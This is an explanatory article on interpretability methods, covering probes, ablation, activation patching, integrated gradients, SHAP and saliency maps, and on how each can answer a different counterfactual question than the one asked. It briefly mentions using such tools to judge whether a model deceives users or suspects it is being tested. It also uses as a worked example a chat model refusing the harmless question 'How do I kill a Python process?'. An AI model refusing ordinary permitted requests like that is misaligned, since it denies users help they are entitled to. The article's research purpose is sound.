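# When an interpretability method answers a different counterfactual question from the one asked

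## What a method measures and what it is taken to show

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Researchers measure something inside a trained model and draw a conclusion from it, such as that a component produces a behaviour, that the model represents a concept, or that the model suspects it is being tested. The measurement is a definite quantity, such as the drop in a score after a researcher deletes one component, or the accuracy of a classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. The conclusion is usually about a counterfactual, meaning what the model would have done if some part of it or its input had been different. Quite often the quantity measured corresponds to a different counterfactual from the one in the conclusion. This mismatch matters most for claims about safety, such as whether a model is deceiving its users, because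 a developer may rely on them when deciding whether to release the model.

### Models and tools

Most of this research now concerns language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A model does this in a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. In the transformer, the usual design, each layer adds its result to a running vector at every token position. Researchers call that vector the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it. Many of the components that add to it are attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.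 One run from input to logits is called a forward pass.

Some tools only observe a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "the model will refuse", from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Verbal readings turn activations into sentences about what the model is representing.

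Other tools change a model's input or activations, or estimate the effect of such a change. Input attribution scores how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a reference value, such as zero or the component's average. Activation patching sets a component's activation to the value it would take under a different input, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) calls the "counterfactual input". Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to change behaviour. Researchers also use ablation and patching to search for circuits, which are subsets of components proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Faithfulness scores measure how well a proposed circuit matches what the model computes.

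The target question is the one a researcher wants answered, such as "does the model rely on this head?". The estimand is the exact quantity a method would compute with unlimited data, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it from the available data. A counterfactual is what the output would have been for the same input if one stated thing had been different. A mismatch occurs when the estimand does not answer the target question. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, describes this mismatch as a gap between an "asked-for" estimand, which a paper's wording implies, and an "identified" one, which the method recovers.

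### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sums up as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is about association, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Doing is about intervention, such as whether a patient's headache will go away if they take an aspirin. Imagining is about counterfactuals, such as whether a headache that went away after a patient took an aspirin would have gone away without it. A trial on other patients cannot settle that last question for certain, because it concerns one person on one occasion that cannot be repeated.

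Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, using the example of refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. At the level of association, a researcher labels many prompts by whether the model refused and tests whether some internal state *h* predicts the label *y*, meaning that p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*). If it does, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this does not show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the rudeness of the request, that affects both *h* and the decision to refuse.

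At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites *h* with a chosen value, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the rate of refusal with the usual rate. Pearl writes this as p(*y* | do(*h*)), where "do" means that somebody set the value rather than observed it. A difference supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may produce the same effect. It also does not show that the edit will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to stop a model from refusing.

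A counterfactual question starts from a single event. For example, after a jailbreak prompt gets a model to comply, a researcher can ask what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse that prompt. The answer applies only to that forward pass unless the researcher has further reason to extend it.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "rung mismatch", after Pearl's ladder of causation, for using evidence at one level to support a claim at the next level up. They distinguish this from an identification gap, where the evidence is at the right level but fits more than one answer. For example, two circuits may each restore a behaviour when patched in, so a researcher who finds one of them should not call it "the circuit".

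### A model with two units

A network small enough to work out by hand illustrates all of this. The input *x* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Unit A computes 5 + *x*, unit B computes *x*, and the output is A. The table gives the change in output for several edits a researcher might make to measure how much A matters.

| Edit | Change at *x* = +1 | Change at *x* = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
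| Set A to zero | −6 | −4 | −5 |
| Set A to its mean, 5 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Set A to its value on the opposite input | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Set B to any value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *x* = +1 the output is 6, and the three edits to A change it by different amounts because they measure different things. Swapping in A's value from the opposite input changes the output by −2, to 4, which is what it would have been had *x* been −1. Setting A to its mean changes the output by −1, because this particular input pushes the output 1 above its average. Zeroing A changes the output by −6, because it also removes the constant 5, which does not depend on *x*. All three results are correct, but a researcher who reports −6 as the strength of the network's response to its input has tripled the true figure of −2.

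The last column can also mislead. The mean edit to A changes the output by an average of 0 across both inputs, the same as removing B, even though A makes up the whole output and B contributes nothing. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives 1 for A and 0 for B.

A probe trained on A recovers *x* with 100% accuracy by subtracting 5. A probe trained on B is also 100% accurate, even though the output depends entirely on A and removing B changes nothing.

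An estimand therefore includes more than the tool used. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as an average, θ = E[*Y*(*X*, *I*)], where *X* is an input drawn from a stated population of inputs, *I* is an intervention drawn from a stated population of interventions, and *Y* is the score. Changing either population or the score changes the claim. For example, one common kind of test replaces randomly selected internal variables with their values on another input. If each variable has a 10% chance of being selected, the score measures how well an explanation holds under mild edits. At 50%, the edits are much harsher. Evaluations nonetheless tend to report only one number.

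### Whether anyone can check a counterfactual about a network

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their argument rests on Pearl's three-step method for answering counterfactual questions. Abduction infers the background conditions from what happened. Action changes the variable in question. Prediction computes the outcome with the changed variable and the same background conditions. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask whether it would have written "Rome" if its fifth-layer activations had taken the values they take on "The Colosseum is in". According to Joshi and colleagues, patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model, a full statement of what depends on what, that abduction and prediction require.

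That objection is reasonable for the patient with the headache, but it mostly fails for a network because the network is itself the structural model. Its code and weights specify how every activation depends on earlier ones. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality and explanation, identifies the background conditions of a deterministic network as the fixed input plus any randomness from outside. Asiaee likewise treats the network as having no internal randomness, so a given input and edit determine every later activation. Abduction then amounts to keeping the same prompt, action to overwriting the fifth layer, and prediction to running the layers above it. Joshi and colleagues come close to granting this themselves. Their codebook for grading other papers places patching on a single prompt at the counterfactual level, and their formula for whether a component was necessary on one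 input compares two outputs that two forward passes would produce.

A language model usually samples each token from the probabilities it has computed, so its text is partly random. As Beckers (2025) points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, everyone agrees that when the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero, running the model on another prompt shows what it would have written for that prompt. Above zero, there is a dispute about whether the counterfactual run should keep the random draws of the actual one. Keeping them in the way earlier methods do biases the counterfactual text towards the actual text, and Beckers prefers a fresh run. The choice can determine the answer. In an example with one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output, Beckers constructs two accounts of the hidden randomness that agree on all the output probabilities,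 yet the output would certainly have flipped under one and certainly not under the other. But the step that computes the probabilities is deterministic at every temperature, so the problem does not arise for a researcher who compares only logits.

"Had this activation been different" can mean two things. A researcher can overwrite the activation and leave everything else as it was, or can find an input that produces the desired activation and run the unmodified network on it. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses the second method, to stay within states that the network can reach. Suppose the toy model outputs A + B, and at *x* = +1, A is 6 and B is 1, so the output is 7. Overwriting A with 4 gives 4 + 1 = 5. Changing the input to −1 also makes A equal 4, but it changes B to −1, so the output is 4 − 1 = 3. Both answers are exact results of rerunning the model.

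Counterfactuals about a concept or a belief are hard to test because they don't specify which activations to change. To answer "Would the model have refused if it had not thought this was a test?", a researcher first has to choose residual stream values to represent "had not thought this was a test". Rerunning the model with those values correctly shows their effect, even if they don't represent what the researcher intended.

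Even a counterfactual about a plain fact can be translated into several different edits. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model answers "Ottawa" and the experimenters try to replace Canada with another country inside the model. One edit swaps two coordinates. Another replaces whatever lies along a set of concept directions and keeps the rest. A third deletes the Canada component and adds an average direction for the new country, at a strength the experimenter picks. Geography provides a check on these edits, because if Australia replaces Canada, the answer should become "Canberra". Researchers have no such check when they edit a model to stop suspecting a test, because they are trying to find out how it should then behave.

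In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well such edits work in BERT, an older language model, using subject-verb agreement. When BERT fills the gap in "the boy with the keys … the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". An edit that makes the subject plural should do so completely, and it should be selective, leaving the number of the other noun unchanged. The grammatical number that BERT encodes can't be observed directly, so the researchers checked each edit with a new set of probes. They found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer. The check is itself only associational. It shows which value a probe can decode after the edit, which may have little to do with the output, as with B in the toy model.

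An edit can also produce the predicted output when the translation is wrong. One popular test matches parts of a network's state to the variables of a proposed algorithm, swaps those parts between inputs, and counts how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In the paper's experiments, language models with random, untrained weights scored 100% on this test for a task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Most researchers allow only linear matchings, which the proof does not cover, but their results then depend on the assumption that the model stores the concept linearly.

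So the verdict of Joshi and colleagues is about right for beliefs and concepts, and too pessimistic for stated edits to stated activations.

### Why a mismatch gives no warning

Unlike many bugs, a mismatch between the question asked and the one the method answers produces no error message or absurd value, because the tool has worked as designed. The figures −6, −1 and −2 all look like importance scores, and nothing in the program's output shows that one of them answers a different question.

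More data does not correct a mismatch between the estimand and the target question. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound that Asiaee uses puts the average of 10,000 independent tests within about 0.014 of the estimand, with 95% confidence. The interval is just as narrow when the estimand has no bearing on the target question, so a large sample can make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

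Ordinary wording also makes it harder to see the gap between what a method measures and what it is taken to show. "Encodes" may mean only that a probe can decode something, or it may mean that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues had language models grade 186 claims from 50 papers, and about half of the claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Few papers spell out their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports the causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions. Some researchers would rather judge a method by its success on practical tasks than by what it explains, but they also need to know whether that success will carry over to new cases.

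Exposing a mismatch takes a different experiment whose result would differ if the conclusion were false. A researcher who has probed B and concluded that the toy model relies on it will get 100% every time they repeat the probe. Removing B shows in one forward pass that the conclusion is wrong, because the output stays at 6.

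## Input attribution and the meaning of an absent feature

Input attribution assigns a score to each feature of a model's input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry on a loan application. People tend to read these scores as counterfactuals, taking a score of 0.3 for a word to mean that the output would have been 0.3 lower without it. But most models cannot run with a feature missing. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so a researcher measuring a pixel's contribution has to replace its value with another, and the score depends on which value they choose.

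### Three formulas

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the slope of the output *f* as feature *x*ᵢ changes and the others stay the same. It compares the input with an almost identical one and doesn't remove the feature, so it is a reliable guide only to small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that the feature doesn't matter, but setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

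Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with *x*′ = 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output. With *x*′ = 1.5, the score is 0 because the output is 1 at both ends. When there are several features, their scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property known as completeness. The scores therefore divide up the difference in output between the input and the reference, so changing the reference can change the total.

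Shapley values come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. Imagine giving the model its features one at a time, in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *S* is the set of features that came before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only those features. SHAP, a popular software package, estimates Shapley values. The formula doesn't specify how to compute *v*(*S*), and because the model always needs a full set of features, researchers have to choose values for the ones outside *S*.

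Two methods can also disagree even when they use the same reference. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, and both are 0 in the reference. Integrated gradients raises the two together, so *x*₁ is always the smaller and gets all the credit, 1. Shapley values bring in one feature at a time, and the output stays at 0 until both are in place, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, but they defend the straight line on formal grounds, as the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove four new versions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. These proofs take the reference input as given,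 so they don't help anyone choose a reference.

### Choosing a reference input

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the reference, because it contains no objects and the classifier's score for it is close to zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that the black parts of a killer whale then get no credit when a classifier recognises the whale, because the formula multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel. A reference of any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts a patient's risk and the reference sets every feature to zero. A patient with a blood sugar of zero then gets an attribution of zero for blood sugar, although that level would be fatal.

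Both scores are calculated correctly. The black pixels contribute nothing to the difference between the photograph and a black picture. Someone who wants to know whether the whale's colour mattered needs a reference picture in which the whale is a different colour.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several reference images that could represent absence. A blurred copy of the photograph gives little credit to smooth areas, because blurring hardly changes them. The image that differs most from the photograph at every pixel avoids this problem, but it represents absence poorly because it carries a lot of information about the original. Random noise gives no credit to pixels it happens to match, though averaging over many noise images evens this out. Averaging over training photographs compares the input with the kind of image the model usually receives. Sturmfels and colleagues don't choose a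 best option, and tests that delete the top-scoring pixels cannot easily identify one, because the deleted pixels must also be replaced with a reference value.

### A feature and its copy

For tabular data, a natural way to fill in absent features is to average over the values they take in the data. The marginal (or interventional) version draws those values from the absent features' overall distribution, ignoring the known features. The conditional (or observational) version draws them from cases that match the known features.

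The difference is easiest to see when one feature copies another. Suppose *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, so the model ignores *x*₂, but in the data *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0. In the observed input, both features are 1.

| Known features | Marginal *v*(*S*) | Conditional *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 1 |
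| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row, where we know only that *x*₂ = 1. The marginal version still draws *x*₁ from its overall distribution, so the average output is 0. The conditional version draws *x*₁ from its distribution given *x*₂ = 1, so *x*₁ is also 1 and the output is 1. In the marginal version, adding *x*₁ raises the output by 1 whether it comes first or second, and adding *x*₂ never changes it, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½.

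The marginal values measure what the model uses, whereas the conditional values measure what its output can be predicted from, and *x*₂ predicts it perfectly. A researcher who reads the conditional ½ as evidence that the model relies on *x*₂ makes the same mistake as one who infers reliance from a probe's accuracy.

The example is a variant of one by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who argue for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They separate the real properties of a person or object from the numbers somebody types into the model. The real properties may cause one another, but the typed numbers affect the output only through the model, and anyone can change one without changing the rest. Averaging over the overall distribution gives exactly the expected result of such a change, with no assumptions about cause and effect in the outside world.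 They also found that the paper introducing SHAP defined its values conditionally, while its software approximated them with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. In the view of Janzing and colleagues, researchers who later tried to improve the approximation were replacing the right quantity with the wrong one.

The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, attribute this objection to Frye and colleagues. In the example, the marginal version evaluates *f* at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, a combination that never occurs. This is harmless when the model ignores *x*₂, but would matter a great deal for the model 10*x*₁ − 9*x*₂. This second model gives the same output as the first on every input in the data, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal there. Its marginal Shapley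 values are 10 and −9, and they depend on outputs at impossible inputs, such as 19 at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1.

Whether the values 10 and −9 are informative depends on whether anyone could change one feature without the other. They describe what would happen if a loan applicant edited one entry on a form, but if the two features always move together, the values describe behaviour that nobody will observe. The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but it gives ½ and ½ for both of these models and also for a model that uses only *x*₂, so it can't show which feature a model uses. Janzing and colleagues are right on that question, and the objection about impossible inputs is better taken as a reason to check how the model behaves on unusual inputs.

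Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the application, and they test one case of each kind. The first is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top ones to their average values, and found that the predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. That is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average.

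In the second case, Chen and colleagues took gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values did, because the dropped genes still got some credit. Here the target question is about the genes, and the model is only a means of answering it. Marginal values did about as well when used with a different regression, which spreads its weights across correlated genes. That regression took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal values suit most uses in which the goal is to explain the model itself.

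Researchers still confuse the marginal and conditional versions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that it uses a conditional estimate for decision trees, but it also describes conditional values as crediting only features relevant to the model's behaviour. The copied-feature example shows that this is false. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both versions on US census data but mistakenly lists Frye and colleagues among the supporters of the marginal one.

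Copied features also cause a problem when a developer retrains a model. One training run may produce a model that uses *x*₁ and the next an equally accurate model that uses *x*₂. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated like this, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. In the example, a ranking faithful to each model flips between runs, while a fixed ranking is wrong about one of the models. The remaining option, calling the features tied, leaves the ranking incomplete.

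### Saliency maps that survive randomization

Researchers often display pixel scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the important pixels are bright. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks like evidence that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

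Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores had changed little. But when the ranking included the signs of the scores, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The reference input explains much of this. With a black reference, the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, so even random gradients produce a speckled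 copy of the photograph. The recognisable part of the map can therefore come from the photograph, while the part that depends on the network is mostly in the signs, which many displays omit.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) reply that the choice of pictures confounds the test. Most of the pictures contain a single object, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight that object. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them, here the espresso, determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. Sturmfels and colleagues make a similar point with handwritten digits, which they altered so that an accurate network and a random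 one should have identical maps.

The replies refute the strongest reading of the original result, that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network altogether. But on ordinary photographs, a user still cannot tell from its map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also judge their maps mainly by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still be wrong about which pixels matter. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) overlooks this when it takes the change in its maps after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend routinely comparing findings with those from a randomized network, but they call this a very low bar.

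### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

People often compute attributions to learn what would happen if a feature changed a little, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot answer such questions in general.

Suppose two models each take a single feature, with a reference value of 0 and an input value of 1. Both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, but the first model's output rises in a straight line, while the second's climbs to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. By completeness, the feature's score is the output at the input minus the output at the reference, which is 1 for both models. But slightly increasing the feature from its input value raises the first model's output and lowers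 the second's, so the score alone doesn't show which way the output will move.

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires the reference to include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, as a black image or a whole training set normally does. Finally, the possible models must be varied enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the input and vary freely elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature can do better than a coin flip in the worst case. Its chance of recognising a rising model and its chance of recognising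 a falling one add up to at most 1, the same total that a coin flip achieves.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often the methods fail on networks that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only nearby inputs, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the gradient is reliable for a small enough change, although nobody can know in advance how small that is for a given network.

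Méloux and colleagues summarise the theorem as a limit on attribution methods in general. That is too broad, because the plain gradient is not complete and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nor does the theorem show that the methods it covers get their own estimands wrong. An integrated-gradients score still correctly divides the difference in the model's output between the input and the reference, but it doesn't show how the model behaves close to the input.

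Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. That inference can fail. Suppose each of two rules raises the measure by 0.1 when applied alone, but applying both leaves it unchanged. Each rule then adds 0.1 if it comes first and subtracts 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, is zero. Yet dropping either rule from a trial that uses both would raise the measure by 0.1.

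Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering the question directly by changing the feature and running the model again. One run is enough for a single specified change, but other tests can take many more. They estimate that, if the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when ten pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms.

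### Words as features

Absence is harder to define for language models, because no word is equivalent to a black pixel. A model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the reference. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, since no token has that embedding. They justify the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents no importance. They tested this on models from before the transformer became standard. Many current language models rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer uses them, so a short vector need not mean an unimportant word. The justification therefore needs to be checked for each model.

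Suppose a chat model refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a program, and a developer wants to know how much the word "kill" contributed. Deleting the word leaves a garbled sentence, so the model may respond to the bad grammar. Replacing the word's vector with zeros tests the model's response to something that is not a word. The marginal version replaces "kill" with a random word from the vocabulary, which usually produces nonsense. The conditional version picks a word that fits the context, which produces sensible questions, but that word will often be "kill" again or a close synonym, making the contribution look small. A tool could report any of these results as the score for "kill", so the score means little unless the reference is also reported.

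If the developer wants to know whether the model would have helped a user who chose a milder word, they can replace "kill" with "stop" and compare the probability of a refusal. This needs no attribution formula, and it takes two forward passes if the wording of the refusal is fixed.

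## Removing a component by zero, mean or swapped values

Ablation raises the same problem as removing an input feature. The later layers still need a value from the removed component, so the researcher has to supply one, and the result depends on which value they choose.

### The replacement values

Let *A*(*x*) be a component's activation on prompt *x*, and let *M*(*x*, *a*) be the model's output when a researcher sets that activation to *a*. The main ablations differ only in the value they use for *a*.

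| Ablation | Replacement value *a* | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean | E[*A*(*X*′)], the average over a set of prompts | What if it gave its average output on every prompt? |
| Resample | *A*(*X*′), for a random prompt *X*′ from the set | What if it responded to some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual | *A*(*x*\*), where *x*\* is *x* with one stated thing changed | What if it responded as though that one thing were different? |
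| Gaussian noise | *A*(*x*) + *Z*, where *Z* is random | What if random error blurred its value? |
| Optimal | The constant that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))] | How well could the model do if the component ignored the prompt? |

In the last row, *M*(*X*) is the unmodified model's output and *L* measures how far apart two outputs are.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output *A*(*x*) into an average μ and a deviation δ(*x*), so that *A*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(*x*). For unit A in the toy model, μ is 5 and δ(*x*) is *x*.

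The two ablations should therefore agree when μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each across several language models. The correlation was about 0.99 or higher in five model families whose average activations are almost zero, but only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose averages often aren't.

Resampling makes a larger change than mean ablation. It swaps δ(*x*) for δ(*X*′), and two independent draws typically differ by about √2 times one draw's distance from the average. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this on an image classifier in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the classifier's twelve blocks, and significantly less in none.

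Mean ablation exactly matches the average result of resampling only if the rest of the network responds linearly to the component, though some researchers use it as an approximation that takes less compute. Suppose the output is *A*², where *A* is the component's value, and *A* is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the others. The output is always 1, even after resampling. But the mean of *A* is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0, which the model never produces in ordinary use.

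### The prompt set is part of the question

Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt is in English, a head that signals "this text is English" sends the same signal on all of them, so the mean and any resampled value also contain it. The head then appears to do nothing, although it might matter a great deal to a model that also handles French.

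Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping activations between two prompts reveals only components that behave differently on them. Swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader or make the answer a country. Similarly, swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation reveals components that track the language, while swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" reveals those that track the landmark.

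Corrupting different names in the same prompt can change which components a method finds. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test of language models, a competent model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, missed most of these heads when they corrupted only the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every technique they tried found all three.

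Prompts can also differ in ways the experimenter didn't intend to test. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares IOI with a task about dates whose prompts all follow one template. Resampling did little damage on the dates task but a lot on IOI, whose prompts have several sentence structures. A resampled activation in IOI often comes from a sentence with a different word at the same position, so part of the damage comes from mismatched words, regardless of what the component does with names.

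### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson applied six ablations to each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token position separately) in GPT-2 small, and measured how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation changed them 11% as much as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation.

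The ranking of the components also depended on the ablation method. Counterfactual ablation replaced the names in each prompt with random ones. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 with the one from optimal ablation, where 1 means an identical ranking. A researcher looking for the most important heads could therefore get different lists from different methods.

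Li and Janson explain the gaps by distinguishing two kinds of harm. An ablation deletes the information a component carried about the prompt, but it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a classifier may rely on one component to tell two equally likely inputs apart. Without that information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite.

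Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, and is meant to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Zero, mean and resample ablation use either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice cannot do better on average than the best constant. Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest average loss of any method whose replacement value doesn't depend on the prompt. Any extra loss under the other three must come from something other than missing information, since the optimal constant also contains no information about the prompt.

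That argument is sound, but choosing the constant to minimise the loss tests something different again, whether the model could manage without the component. Suppose units A and B both carry *x*, and the model outputs A unless A equals 9, in which case it outputs B. In ordinary use A is never 9, so B has no effect. Optimal ablation sets A to 9, so the model outputs B and the loss is zero. The model could therefore manage without A, but it would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't rely on A in ordinary use.

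Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate unused mechanisms, but they consider this unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that on IOI, GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others fail. Optimal ablation also requires searching for the best constant for each component, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that this becomes impractical as models grow.

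### Noise and swapped words

Researchers who use Gaussian noise usually add it to the embeddings of the key words in the input, with enough noise that the model no longer gives its original answer. They then restore one component at a time to its original value and see which restorations recover the answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the key words with similar ones, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

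Adding noise to prompts and swapping words in them gave different results when groups of adjacent MLP blocks were restored in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, which looks like where the model retrieves the fact, but with swapped words the peak was barely noticeable. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On IOI, the two methods also picked out different sets of heads.

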